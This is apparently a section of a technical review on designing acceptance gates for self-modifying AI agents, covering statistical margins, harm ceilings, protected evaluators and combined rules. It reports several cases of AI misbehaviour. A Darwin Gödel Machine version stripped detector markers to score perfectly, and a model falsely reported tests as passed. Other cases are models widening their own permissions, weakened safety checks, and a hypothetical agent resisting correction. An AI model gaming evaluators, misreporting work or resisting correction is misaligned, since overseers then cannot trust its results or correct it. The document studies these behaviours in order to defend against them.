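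Take scores between 0 and 1, so that differences lie in [−1, 1] and W_s is 2. Let the slack be 0.02, which is what a candidate exactly as safe as the incumbent has when the margin is 0.02. With eight dimensions, a 5% error rate and 80% power,

n_s ≥ 4 / (2 × 0.0004) × (1.731 + 1.921)² ≈ 67,000.

If each dimension has its own test set, that comes to more than 530,000 pairs, or over a million runs. Changing one number at a time shows what drives the total:

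| Change | Pairs per dimension |
|---|---|
| None | 67,000 |
| Slack of 0.04 instead of 0.02 | 17,000 |
| 1 dimension instead of 8 | 45,000 |
| 32 dimensions | 79,000 |
| Error rate of 2.5%, the usual standard in drug trials | 74,000 |
| 5% error rate divided among 100 candidates | 109,000 |

Slack has the largest effect on the number of test cases needed, because halving it quadruples that number. Extra dimensions and a stricter error rate add fairly few cases, so a gate that can run enough cases for the test at all can usually be strict.

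These numbers are high because the formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only how far a score could move, not how much it usually does. If a small edit changes the result on only 5% of cases, a standard normal approximation requires about 1,600 pairs instead of 67,000. Zhang, Wu and Qian warn that such approximations have no strict guarantee, and they can be inaccurate when very few cases differ. Exact tests for paired pass-or-fail results avoid this problem and still need far fewer cases than Hoeffding's inequality.

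Rare harms need smaller margins and therefore more cases. If the incumbent causes harm in 0.2% of runs, a margin of 2 points would let that rise to 2.2%, eleven times the current rate. A margin of 0.1 points would be more reasonable. With that margin and eight dimensions, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 27 million pairs per dimension. The normal approximation gives about 51,000 if the two versions cause harm on different cases. Running 51,000 pairs per dimension would still take a long time for an agent whose runs last an hour each, but a developer could manage it for short automated tests.

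### Choosing the margin

Drug regulators have argued about margins for decades, and their methods carry over surprisingly well to AI systems. The FDA first estimates the existing drug's benefit over a placebo, because a margin larger than that benefit would allow a new drug that does nothing. In pooled trials, streptokinase lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, and the FDA used the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 2.1 points, to be cautious. It then decides how much of that benefit is acceptable to lose. For the new drug, reteplase, it chose half, giving a margin of 1.05 points.

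To set a margin, an AI developer could first test the incumbent with and without its safeguards. If the safeguards lower the harm rate by 4 points, a candidate that had lost them all could pass with a margin of 4 points, so the margin has to be well below that.

The FDA acknowledges that the second step is a judgement. EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, objected to this step in comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, calling the decision subjective and probably often not well understood. It proposed that a drug should only have to satisfy the first step to count as effective. That may be a fair standard for whether a drug works at all, but it would be far too weak for a safety gate, because a candidate would only have to be safer than a system with no safeguards.

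The FDA's guidance covers effectiveness and explicitly excludes safety comparisons. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) covers them and bases the margin on an acceptable increase in risk. It also warns against setting the margin as a fixed fraction of a benefit without considering what the loss would mean for patients. If an AI system's safeguards cut its harm rate from 20% to 1%, a rule that a change must keep at least half of that benefit would let the rate rise to 10.5%.

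Other advice in the EMA's draft applies almost unchanged to AI developers. They should not choose or change the margin after seeing results, because nobody can then be sure that the results didn't influence it. They also should not choose a margin just because their test is big enough to meet it. If 200 cases can only rule out a loss of 10 points, and 10 points is too much, the test cannot show that the candidate is acceptable.

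The FDA and the EMA disagree about whether an advantage elsewhere can justify a larger margin. The FDA allows this if the new drug has a proven advantage, such as fewer side effects. The EMA accepts that a proven advantage can make up for a modest loss in the final assessment, but it does not let developers widen the margin in advance because they expect one. The stricter position seems right for a self-modifying system, because almost every candidate that reaches the gate is expected to be more capable. If that expected gain could widen the safety margin, the gate would again allow safety to be traded for capability, which the separate scores were meant to prevent.

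Another reason to be stricter than drug regulators is that an AI system may benefit its developer and their customers while harming someone else. A company's coding agent, for example, may finish more jobs but leak the data of people who don't benefit from its work. By contrast, a patient who takes a slightly less effective drug with fewer side effects gets both the loss and the benefit.

A margin is easier to judge when expressed as a number of people or events. Even a margin of 0.1 percentage points permits up to 1,000 additional harmful runs over a million jobs. The EMA recommends consulting experts or patient representatives when clinical evidence is thin. The equivalent here would be to ask the people who might be harmed, or their representatives, whether they accept that number. The developer shouldn't decide alone, because it has an interest in a larger margin.

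An average can also hide who is affected. If the harm rate rises by 0.1 points overall but all of the increase falls on 5% of users, the harm rate for those users rises by 2 points. Testing them as a separate slice would reveal this, and under the intersection-union test an extra slice doesn't increase the error rate. But someone has to think of the slice first and collect enough cases for it. Even within a slice, the average can stay the same while some people become safer and others less safe.

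Margins can be absolute or relative. A relative margin might allow the harm rate to rise by at most a quarter of its current value. According to the FDA, relative measures tend to be more stable when the underlying rates differ between groups of patients. For a self-modifying system, a relative margin usefully tightens as the incumbent gets safer, but it also loosens as the incumbent gets more dangerous. In this example, the harm rate could rise by 0.05 percentage points from 0.2%, but by 0.25 percentage points from 1%. A relative margin therefore needs an absolute ceiling as well.

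### Tests that cannot show a difference

Careless testing can help a worse drug pass a non-inferiority trial, although it usually makes it harder to show that a new drug is better. If patients forget their pills or doctors record symptoms badly, the new drug and the one it is compared with look more alike than they are. The FDA and the EMA both warn about this.

A gate can accept a change whose harm exceeds the margin if testers count crashed runs as harmless. Suppose half the test runs crash before they reach the dangerous step. A real rise of 4 percentage points in the harm rate then appears as a rise of 2. With a margin of 3 points and enough cases, the candidate passes. Adding more cases makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

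Where it is ethical, the EMA prefers trials with three groups, including one on a placebo, because the placebo group shows whether the trial can detect a difference at all. AI developers can easily do the equivalent by running a version with its safeguards switched off on the same cases, in an isolated environment. If the test cannot distinguish that version from the incumbent, a similar score for the candidate is not evidence that it is as safe as the incumbent.

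### Tests with too little data

Zhang, Wu and Qian also tried their gate on real data, and it kept the incumbent in all five runs. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it further on only the digits 0 to 4, which lowered its overall accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. They blended the old and new weights and used development data to choose the best blend. To replace the incumbent, the chosen blend had to pass a non-inferiority test on each of the ten digits, with a margin of 3 points.

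They then trained the network further on all ten digits, which raised its average accuracy to 95.9%. The blends they chose were also more accurate than the incumbent, averaging at least 95.4% on separate reporting data, but all five failed again.

The cause was the small test, which had only 35 to 37 cases per digit, so a single extra mistake used up almost the whole margin. With 36 cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives an uncertainty of 41 points, so a candidate would have had to beat the incumbent by about 38 points on every digit. The incumbent was usually above 90% already, so even a perfect network could not have passed. Just bringing the uncertainty below 3 points would take about 6,700 cases per digit, and the whole dataset has 1,797 images.

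A less conservative test would have needed fewer cases, but still more than the 36 available. Suppose a candidate gives the same answers as the incumbent on all 36. A candidate whose true error rate is 3 percentage points higher would produce that result about a third of the time (0.97³⁶ = 33%), so no valid test at the 5% level could accept the candidate on that evidence. Acceptance would require at least 99 cases without a new mistake. Developers should do this calculation before running the gate, because a gate that cannot accept any realistic candidate wastes test cases.

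The second example comes from *Stateful CARS*, in which Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) study ways to make language-model agents follow fixed rules. In a small part of this work, they gave a customer-service agent a memory of failed tool calls, so that it could avoid repeating them, and compared it with the same agent without the memory on 15 retail tasks. They wanted to show that the memory did not lower task reward by more than 0.10. This tested capability rather than safety, but the statistics are the same.

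Four of the six comparisons failed only because their intervals were wider than the margin, which is not evidence that the memory was either harmful or harmless. Two comparisons with the same model and settings gave differences of −0.133 and +0.133, a loss of two tasks out of 15 in one and a gain of two in the other.

Combining all six comparisons gave 90 pairs of runs, but these covered only 15 different tasks. Shihab and colleagues therefore treated each task as one unit, and found an average difference of zero with an interval from −0.089 to +0.100. The lower end is just inside the margin, so a gate that applied the rule mechanically would have accepted the change. They nevertheless concluded that the sample was too small to certify it, which seems right because an interval based on 15 tasks is only approximate and this one was inside the margin by only 0.011. They estimate that a proper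 test would need 150 to 1,500 tasks, which is 10 to 100 times as many.

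## Hard invariants

A *hard invariant* is a yes-or-no property that every accepted version must have, however capable it is. Thresholds and margins both allow some harm, but some properties should have no exceptions. For example, an agent that rewrites its own tests even once can make all its later scores worthless.

Software engineers use invariants in the same sense. *An Engaging Undergraduate Intro to Model Checking in Software Engineering Using TLA+* (2024) teaches the idea with a microwave oven, whose radiation must be off whenever the door is open:

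door = open ⟹ radiation = off.

Students describe the oven as a set of states with steps between them. A *model checker*, a program that works through every state the description can reach, then looks for a violation. It finds one in which someone presses start while the door is open. The students change the description so that the oven can start only when the door is closed, but the checker quickly finds another violation.

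Unlike an invariant, even a very strict threshold has a number that someone must choose by weighing harm against lost benefits, so every large gain in capability is a reason to reconsider it. A threshold also applies to an average, which can stay within the limit despite a few violations, whereas a single violation breaks an invariant.

The third difference is in the evidence. After 3,000 runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is still about 0.1%. But if the agent's account has no permission to write to the test files, the permission settings alone are enough to rule out such writes, provided that the operating system enforces them.

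Some strict rules still depend on sampling. *HarnessX* (2026), a system that evolves agent harnesses, gives the agent two tries per task and rejects any edit that makes it fail a task it previously solved. In one experiment, five similar edits passed while small interactions built up between them, and a sixth caused a visible regression of 14%, although no single edit had broken the rule.

### What to protect

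The most useful invariants protect the machinery that tests, records and limits the system:

| What it protects | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and test data | The system cannot write to the tests, the scoring code or the held-out cases | A candidate passes by changing the test |
| Logs | Every tool call leaves a record that the system cannot alter | Testers miss harms and undercount them |
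| Permissions and spending limits | No version can raise its own limits | An accepted version gains powers that nobody tested |
| Ability to restore | Operators can always switch back to a working earlier version | A bad change becomes permanent |
| The gate | No candidate can edit, skip or restart the acceptance process | Every other rule becomes optional |

Written instructions protect hard invariants poorly. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026), some requests led models to widen their own permissions, and rephrasing a request was enough to get around a prohibition. As an alternative, the paper tests a *write-time floor*, a limit that software applies when the agent tries to save a change to its own settings.

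The code that produces logs needs protection from edits. *PACE* (2026), a method for small self-improving agents, does not allow edits to the functions the agent uses to call its language model, so any logging inside those functions stays in place after every change.

An invariant requiring that earlier versions can be restored guarantees less than it appears to. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that self-modifying agents become harder to govern when changes are fast, hard to reverse and closely tied to later behaviour. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that a robot's grippers wear and its calibration drifts, so restored software may no longer match the hardware.

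The gate needs protection partly because a system could use it to resist correction. In a position paper on agentic safety, Wang and colleagues describe an agent whose acceptance rule has come to treat being easier to teach as a performance risk. Such an agent could pass today's audits and still reject any edit that would let people steer it again. They conclude that a gate is meaningful only if the system cannot edit it, something outside the system enforces it, or changes to it must satisfy the same invariant as other changes.

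### Why the evaluator comes first

Every threshold and margin depends on the evaluator's results, so a candidate that corrupts the evaluator can pass them all. This happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting coding agent from the first section.

The experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) concerned invented tool use. When its input became very long, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using any tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers wanted the system to stop this by rewriting its agent.

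To make invented tool calls detectable, the agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version ran on three tasks and received an average score between 0 and 2. It earned one point for avoiding invented calls, and a second only if it also used tools in every call to the model.

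During the 150 rounds, version 96 scored 1.67 and made real progress. Version 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers the detector looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone, and hadn't solved the problem. A gate that compared scores would have ranked version 114 above version 96.

The edit looks like ordinary cleanup. A comment in the code says to use a structured format instead of text markers, and the new records still contain each tool's name, input and result. They would therefore have satisfied an invariant that only required a log of tool calls. But the detector needed every real tool call to produce the marker.

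The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent and found that this made this kind of cheating less frequent, but the agent could still edit the code that supplied the detector's evidence. Protection has to cover every step between an event and its score. In this case, the isolated environment around the agent could have counted tool calls independently, and the gate could have rejected any version whose markers did not match that count.

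Gong and colleagues point out that a fixed evaluator can still be biased and favour the wrong changes. If developers revise the evaluator using outputs it has already selected, they may reinforce its blind spots.

### Three ways to enforce an invariant

The strongest method is usually to keep a component where the system cannot edit it. For instance, the evaluator can run on a separate machine, under an account the agent has no password for. Nobody then has to recognise harmful edits to that component, because the system cannot make any. The Darwin Gödel Machine protects its archive of versions and its rule for selecting parents this way. Zhang and colleagues also suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest.

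Developers can also check a candidate's code or configuration mechanically before it runs. A script can compare the *hash* of each protected file, a short fingerprint that changes when the file does, with a stored value. It can also reject a configuration that asks for permissions outside an approved list. This works well for settings but less well for programs, which may download or generate more code once they start. (A later section covers what proof can and cannot establish about programs.)

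The remaining method is to block forbidden actions at run time. The coding agent in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) has three such checks on every action that reads or changes its workspace:

- One works out where a file path really leads and rejects anything outside the project, including paths that use links to get out.
- Another refuses to overwrite a file that the agent has not read in the current session, and uses a hash to detect changes made by others.
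- The last sorts each action into allow, ask or deny.

The agent receives a refusal as an ordinary error message, so it can try something else.

Run-time checks have to come before the action. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026) describes ContractGuard, which compares a tool's output with the effects the tool declared and discards undeclared effects before they can influence later decisions. But by then the tool has already run, so ContractGuard cannot undo a sent email or a money transfer.

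### The protected verification layer

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical tests. It lets a system change its model, training procedure or task code, but not the *protected verification layer*. This layer consists of the evaluator, access to the data used to confirm a candidate, the code for the statistical test, and the record of the error budget, which is a total allowance for false acceptances.

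The budget record may look like bookkeeping, but the guarantee depends on it. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of accepting a bad candidate, and a crash erases the record of failed tests. A system that tries 20 bad candidates and crashes after each failure gets one accepted with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%,

while the record shows a single test at 5%. Wu and colleagues therefore have the gate reserve each test's share of the budget in permanent storage before it sees any results. Failed and interrupted tests count too.

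The deployed version must also be exactly the one that passed. Self-Harness would break this rule when it merges separately tested edits into a new harness. Ordinary database transactions and hashes are enough to enforce the rule.

Wu and colleagues assume that the layer works correctly, so their guarantee doesn't cover a bug in the evaluator or a way to bypass it. Their system is also more restricted than the original Gödel machine, which could rewrite even its own verifier. A test result obtained under one acceptance rule is no evidence that a different rule is sound, so any change to the layer needs its own justification.

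### One implementation: Falsifiable Release Gates

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, applies many of these ideas in Antahkarana, a runtime (software that runs an agent and carries out its actions). Each new capability has to pass tests that Soni wrote before building it, and all earlier tests have to keep passing. The first six gates form a ladder on which each step makes the next one safer to build:

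| Gate | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Operators can reconstruct any past decision and restore earlier baselines in under a second | Tested on 20 cases |
| G8 | Instructions planted by an attacker never cause a real action | Tested: 432 of 432 attacks blocked |
| G9 | The system learns from feedback without loosening its own limits | Tested: missed detections fell from 50–67% to zero on three data sets, with no false alarms |
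| G10 | A supervisor can stop any agent within one tick, the runtime's unit of time | Tested: no actions after a stop |
| G11 | Each customer's data stays separate | Tested: one customer's key could not decrypt another's data |
| G12 | No action bypasses the central control | Machine-checked in a model with 291 states |

Six standing invariants apply at every gate:

1. Every action goes through the control ring, which approves or blocks it.
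2. The system may tighten its own policy, but only a person may loosen it.
3. Every decision, by a model or a person, leaves a tamper-evident record.
4. The control software works with hashes of sensitive content, so it doesn't need to store the content.
5. A capability costs nothing until someone uses it.
6. The tests for a capability exist before the capability does.

The control ring enforces the first invariant by issuing a single-use token for each action it approves. The components that act on the outside world do so only when given a valid token, so a model can propose any action but cannot carry it out without approval.

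Soni checked three properties in all 291 states: no action happens without a valid token, no action follows a supervisor's stop, and no token works twice. Soni also deliberately broke the model in three ways, and the checker found the violations in 4, 8 and 5 steps. This test is valuable because a faulty checker that always reports success would also have passed the original model. A summary table suggests that all six numbered action-safety invariants hold over the 291 states, but the text describes exhaustive checks of only these three properties. Only the first of the six standing invariants is clearly among the three.

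The model also leaves out the learned component that scores how risky an action is. If that component rates a dangerous action as safe, the ring issues a valid token and the action breaks no invariant. Soni replayed a million synthetic records of permitted actions through the model, and it rejected none. This mainly shows that the model is not too strict. It does not show that the real software behaves like the model. The 432 blocked attacks are ordinary test evidence. If they were independent, the true success rate of such attacks could still be about 0.7%.

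Antahkarana's first form of self-modification can change only policy rules. The proposer writes its changes in a small language that has terms for thresholds and blocked categories but none for the evaluator or the gate, so it can't express an edit to either. Other software determines whether a change tightens or loosens the policy, and rejects proposals whose effects the system failed to predict. In the demonstration, the system lowered its notification threshold from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59, and the gate accepted the change automatically because it made the policy stricter.

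A later release also lets the system improve its own capability. Its gate accepts only strict, verified gains on fresh tests, and operators must be able to reverse each change in one step. Soni checked the gate's logic on all 72 inputs it can receive. This shows that the gate responds correctly when a gain is reported as verified, but it doesn't test whether the report is true. In one run with a real model, accuracy rose from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected a candidate whose confidence had risen without a gain in accuracy.

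The action-safety invariants survived six further releases, while the test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests. But Soni designed the system, the invariants and the tests, and acknowledges this self-grading as a fundamental limitation. A planned outside challenge was not complete when the paper appeared.

### A safeguard can be present and no longer work

Kumar, Talreja and Jha (2026) make this criticism in *Gate Presence Is Not a Safety Invariant*. Their solution, according to *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026), is a *semantic floor*, which requires an edited safeguard to behave like a reference version of that safeguard.

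Experiments by So and colleagues suggest that the problem is real. They had a model make an agent's harness cheaper to run. The model rarely deleted a safety check, but it did rewrite the text inside the checks. When the rewritten checks worked alone, they let through 19 percentage points more harm than the originals (interval 8 to 31). A rule that only required each check to exist would have missed this.

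For a permission check, developers could build a semantic floor from a fixed list of requests and require the edited check to give the same verdict as the reference on each one. However, the list covers only the requests someone thought of, so the floor is still partly a sampled test. Comparing every possible input is feasible only when there are few, as with Soni's 72 inputs. Freezing the safety text also prevents such rewrites (a later section gives the results), but the frozen text may have a different effect if something around it changes.

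### Many harms do not fit a rule

In the theory behind *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a safety property is one whose every violation occurs at a definite point in the record of actions and cannot be repaired afterwards. "Never delete a file without approval" is a safety property, but "Answer every complaint eventually" is not, because at any point there may still be time to answer. A violation of "Never mislead a customer" may happen at a definite moment, but no simple program can reliably recognise it.

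When developers can't check a property directly, they often substitute a rule they can check. For example, they might block outgoing messages that contain a customer number to try to prevent leaks. The agent could still describe the customer precisely enough to identify them. The rule is worth having, but following it doesn't show that the agent keeps secrets.

Invariants are still useful, though this objection limits what they can do. A developer who cannot define deception well enough for a mechanical check can still use human reviewers or a judge model to estimate how often it happens. Invariants can then prevent the system from altering those tests, their records or the limit on the result.

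### A bad invariant blocks good changes

Rules that an agent writes for itself are especially likely to block too much. *MetaAct* (2026) lets agents propose guards that block certain actions, then replays past runs to decide which guards to keep. On SciWorld, a simulated science environment, this selection cut the rate of wrongly blocked actions from 8.4% to 2.5%, but it also reduced protection, with coverage falling from 23 of 23 to 16 of 23. Developers can test a rule this way before making it permanent.

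Rules written by people can fail too. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, built a gate to slow down the AI agents working on a music app. The gate's paperwork checks all passed, but it missed every real bug. When every page of the app later went blank during a concert, the gate blocked the rollback, so Meiklejohn had to restore the earlier version directly through the hosting service.

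That gate required every change to pass it, even if this stopped the operator from restoring a working version. Restoring a version that has already passed should therefore use a separate route that the ordinary gate cannot block. Soni's rule about tightening carries a similar risk. If a system can make itself stricter without asking but needs a person to reverse the change, it may gradually block more legitimate work. A stricter rule could also make the system less safe, for example by stopping an agent from sending an alarm.

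### Changing an invariant

An invariant limits what the system can change, but the people responsible for the system sometimes need to revise the invariant because a detector has a bug or a new tool needs new permissions. Developers will eventually bypass an invariant that can't be revised. But if a revision can go through the ordinary gate, a candidate can remove the rule that would have stopped it.

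Changes to the rules should go through a separate procedure with separate authority, in line with the independent verification and authorisation that Gong and colleagues recommend. The system may report a problem with a rule, but someone else writes and approves the revision. Before the revision takes effect, the new check must catch every deliberately broken version that the old one caught, except any that the revision is meant to permit, and the incumbent version must pass it. The error budget carries over, so a revision doesn't give the system a fresh allowance for mistakes.

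Human approval is not enough without those tests. *HarnessX* can require it for edits above a chosen level of risk, but its automated experiments never used that option, so they provide no evidence about how well reviewers would do. A busy reviewer could easily have approved version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, because its edit replaced text markers with a neater record of the same tool calls.

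## Combining the three tests in one acceptance rule

Invariants, thresholds and margins each let some bad changes through, so a gate needs all three. It must also require the candidate to be demonstrably better at something, because otherwise there is no reason to accept the change.

Before testing, developers freeze the candidate and record its *declared goals*, the scores it should improve. They also fix the limits, the error rates and the number of runs, and draw fresh test cases. The gate then follows these steps and stops at the first failure:

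1. Check every hard invariant. If the candidate breaks one, reject it.
2. For each harm rate, calculate the upper 95% confidence bound on the candidate's true rate. If a bound reaches its ceiling, reject the candidate.
3. For each safety dimension, calculate the upper 95% bound on the loss of safety compared with the incumbent. If a bound reaches its margin, reject the candidate.
4. For each declared goal, calculate a lower confidence bound on the improvement. If none is above zero, reject the candidate.
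5. Otherwise, put exactly the tested version into use.

When the rule rejects a candidate, the incumbent stays in use. But a candidate that crosses a dangerous-capability ceiling can still go into use once stronger safeguards are in place.

Invariants come first because checking them takes few resources, and because no later result can be trusted if the candidate can alter its own logs. The order of the other steps affects only how many resources the testing takes.

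Each candidate in the next table fails one step and would pass the others. The ceiling is 2%, the margin is 1 percentage point, and there are enough tests to measure the rates accurately. The first three candidates complete more tasks than the incumbent.

| Candidate | Rejected by | Why the other steps miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the audit log | Invariants | Its measured harm has not risen |
| Harm rate rises from 1.5% to 2.2% | Threshold | The rise is only 0.7 points |
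| Harm rate rises from 0.2% to 1.5% | Margin | The new rate is still below 2% |
| Scores the same as the incumbent | Required gain | Nothing has got worse |

The last rejection is justified because any change can carry a harm that the tests don't cover, and that risk isn't worth taking when the change brings no benefit.

Requiring a gain can block useful changes, because a test can easily miss a small improvement. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) do not require one in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. Their gate accepts an update once a test rules out a task-performance loss as large as the margin. Across six combinations of model and benchmark, the final versions scored an average of 24.84 points higher than the starting ones, a larger gain than under any other gate they tried. A system can therefore improve without proving each gain, at least when its proposals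 are mostly good. However, their gate tests only task performance, and the reason for requiring a gain is that a change may carry unmeasured safety risks.

### Which tests need a correction

A candidate has to pass every safety test, so those tests need no correction for multiple testing (the intersection-union test from the section on margins). In step 4, a candidate needs to show a gain on only one declared goal, so each extra goal gives it another chance to pass by luck. If the gate tests five goals at the 5% level each, a candidate that improves none of them will show a false gain on at least one up to 23% of the time. Testing each goal at the 1% level brings the total back to 5% or less.

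Companies that run experiments on their products face the same asymmetry. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule used at the music service Spotify. Its core is to release a change if at least one success metric improves and every "guardrail" metric is non-inferior. For example, a change meant to increase music listening must not cut podcast listening by more than the margin. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) reports that experimenters often correct the guardrail tests for multiple testing too, which is unnecessary and makes good changes harder to release.

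Guardrails reduce statistical power, as the section on margins showed. With one goal and eight safety dimensions, developers can give a good candidate an 80% chance of passing all nine tests by planning each test so that the candidate has at most a 2.2% risk of failing it.

Spotify's rule also checks whether the experiment was valid, for example whether the two groups of users have the expected sizes. A gate should also confirm that both versions ran on the same cases and that neither crashed unusually often.

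### The acceptability condition from medical software

The idea of combining margins with a required gain was already in use for medical software. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers of machine-learning devices describe their planned changes and a procedure for checking them. Once the agency approved the procedure, the company could update its software without a new review each time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, worked out what such a procedure might accept.

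Let m_k(f) be the true performance of model f on endpoint k, with higher values better, and let ε_k be the margin. An update from f to f′ is acceptable if

m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε_k for every k, and m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one k.

One of their examples is ContaCT, which looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans. It had a sensitivity of 87% (the share of blockages it finds) and a specificity of 89% (the share of clear scans it does not flag). With margins of 5 points, an update with 84% sensitivity and 93% specificity would be acceptable. One with 80% and 97% would not, because it misses too many blockages, and one with 86% and 88% would not, because it improves neither measure.

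Feng and colleagues argue for requiring an improvement because drug and device makers have changed products to extend patents, to sell a supposedly better version, or to make it harder for competitors to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

Their condition puts a margin on every endpoint, and a gate for a self-modifying system should likewise protect capabilities other than the declared goal. Otherwise, the gate could accept a change that makes a coding agent fix more bugs but refuse more harmless requests. However, the condition sets no invariants or absolute limits, and the required gain can come from any endpoint. A series of acceptable swaps can therefore leave every endpoint worse than at the start, as their simulations, covered in the next section, show.

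### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a coding agent proposes a change to its harness, with the declared goal of completing more tasks. The harm is deleting files without permission. The ceiling is 2% of runs, and the margin is 1 point.

Both versions attempt the same 1,000 tasks. The candidate alone solves 110 and the incumbent alone solves 60, so the candidate's success rate is 5 percentage points higher. Both versions also run on the same 3,000 harm tests. The incumbent causes harm in 30 tests and the candidate in 45. Both versions cause harm in 15 of the tests, the incumbent alone in 15 and the candidate alone in 30.

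For the ceiling, only the candidate's own rate matters. It is 45/3,000, or 1.5%, and the usual normal approximation gives an upper bound of

1.5% + 1.645 × √(0.015 × 0.985 / 3,000) ≈ 1.87%.

An exact calculation gives about 1.92%, which is also below 2%.

For the margin, the gate uses the cases on which the versions differ. The rise is (30 − 15)/3,000, or 0.5 points, and its upper bound is

0.5 points + 1.645 × √[(45/3,000 − 0.005²) / 3,000] ≈ 0.87 points.

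The same formula applied to the tasks gives a lower bound of about 2.9 points on the gain.

| Step | Measured | 95% bound | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariants | No protected file or setting changed | None needed | No violation | Pass |
| Threshold | 1.5% harmful runs | 1.87% | Below 2% | Pass |
| Margin | Rise of 0.5 points | 0.87 points | Below 1 point | Pass |
| Gain | 5 points more tasks solved | At least 2.9 points | Above 0 | Pass |

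The gate accepts the change. If the test cases resemble real use, the new version would complete about 5,000 more tasks over 100,000 jobs and cause about 500 more harmful deletions. The rise in harm is probably not due to chance, since even the lower bound is about 0.13 points. The developers agreed to accept up to 1,000 more harmful deletions when they set the margin at 1 point. If 500 now seems too many, the margin was too wide, and they should tighten it before testing the next candidate.

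Spotify's rule might have stopped this change because it also tests every success and guardrail metric for deterioration. A metric can pass its margin test and still block a release if it has clearly got worse. In a safety gate, the deterioration test has the same drawback as the no-detected-harm rule, because developers could improve a candidate's chances by testing less. A sensible compromise is to send candidates that pass the margin tests but show clear deterioration to a human reviewer, who may reject them but may not waive any other step.

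With 600 harm tests and the same rates, the incumbent causes harm in 6 runs and the candidate in 9. The measured rise is still 0.5 points, but the upper bound on the rise is now about 1.3 points, and the upper bound on the candidate's harm rate is about 2.3%. The candidate fails both steps because 600 tests provide too little evidence.

The gate should record whether a candidate failed because it was harmful or because there was too little evidence, since the developers' next step depends on the reason. In the formal model of Chen and colleagues, a system can commit, ignore or quarantine an update. Quarantine suits a promising candidate while developers plan a larger test on fresh cases. Even with 3,000 tests, the result depends partly on chance. If the measured rates are the true ones, this candidate would pass the margin test about seven times in ten.

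If the change also edits the audit log, it fails at step 1 regardless of the 5-point gain, and the gate doesn't need to run the other tests.

### Weighted sums

A simpler rule would combine the results into one number. For example, it could accept a candidate if

task gain − λ × rise in harm > 0,

with both measured in percentage points. The weight λ says how many points of task success it takes to make up for one point of harm. The candidate above passes if λ is below 10.

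As with the combined score in the section on measurement, putting more weight on safety only increases the performance gain needed to offset a given rise in harm. With λ at 20, the rule rejects this candidate. But a gain as large as the 40.6 points that Zhang and colleagues achieved for GLM-5 on AppWorld with Self-Harness would still offset a two-point rise in the harm rate. That rise would triple a harm rate of 1% and take it past the ceiling.

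The best argument for a weighted sum is that fixed margins ignore the size of a benefit. Suppose a ContaCT update gains 8 percentage points of sensitivity but loses 5.5 points of specificity. In 1,000 scans, 100 of them with a blockage, it would find 8 more blockages and raise about 50 more false alarms. Many doctors would probably accept that trade-off, but the update would fail a 5-point margin. Feng and colleagues illustrate their condition with a similar model, which is probably better overall but has lost too much on one endpoint.

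A weighted sum is reasonable here because both kinds of error affect the same patients, and doctors can estimate how much harm each one does. Neither condition usually holds for a general-purpose agent. Even at Spotify, where the stakes are much lower, Schultzberg and colleagues say that a good combined metric takes long research and wide agreement within the company, and that experimenters can find its results hard to understand.

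Weighted sums are still useful before the gate. If a proposer has produced 50 candidates, developers can compare their weighted sums on development cases to choose which one to test. Poor weights then waste time but can't get a harmful change accepted.

### The strict Pareto rule

At the other extreme, a strict Pareto rule accepts a candidate only if no measured score is worse and at least one is better. This is the acceptability condition applied to observed scores, with every margin set to zero.

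It doesn't require anyone to choose weights or margins, and it stops a developer from using a generous margin to excuse a loss. It works well for checks whose results never vary, such as whether a permission filter gives the right verdict on a fixed list of requests. Rejecting a proposal also does little harm when new ones are easy to generate, because the system can try again.

Problems arise when results vary from run to run. Suppose a candidate is exactly as safe as the incumbent, and their results differ on 30 of 3,000 harm tests. The candidate will look worse by chance 43% of the time. With eight independent safety dimensions like this one, it will pass all eight only about 1% of the time.

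Feng and colleagues are right that a zero margin is overly strict in some scenarios, but it can also be too lenient when the test is too small to reveal a loss. If a change adds new harmful cases that raise the harm rate from 1% to 2%, there is about a 40% chance that none of them will appear in 90 tests.

### Gates in use

Self-Harness, SHE and Enmo Safety all have gates close to the strict Pareto rule, but they compare different things:

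| Gate | Accepts a candidate if | Verdict on the worked candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | Neither group of tasks has fewer passes, and one has more | Accept, if both task groups hold up |
| SHE | The safety score rises and the utility score does not fall | Reject |
| Enmo Safety | The unsafe rate does not rise, refusals of harmless requests stay within a tolerance, and one of the two improves | Reject |
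| Combined rule | It passes all the steps above | Accept |

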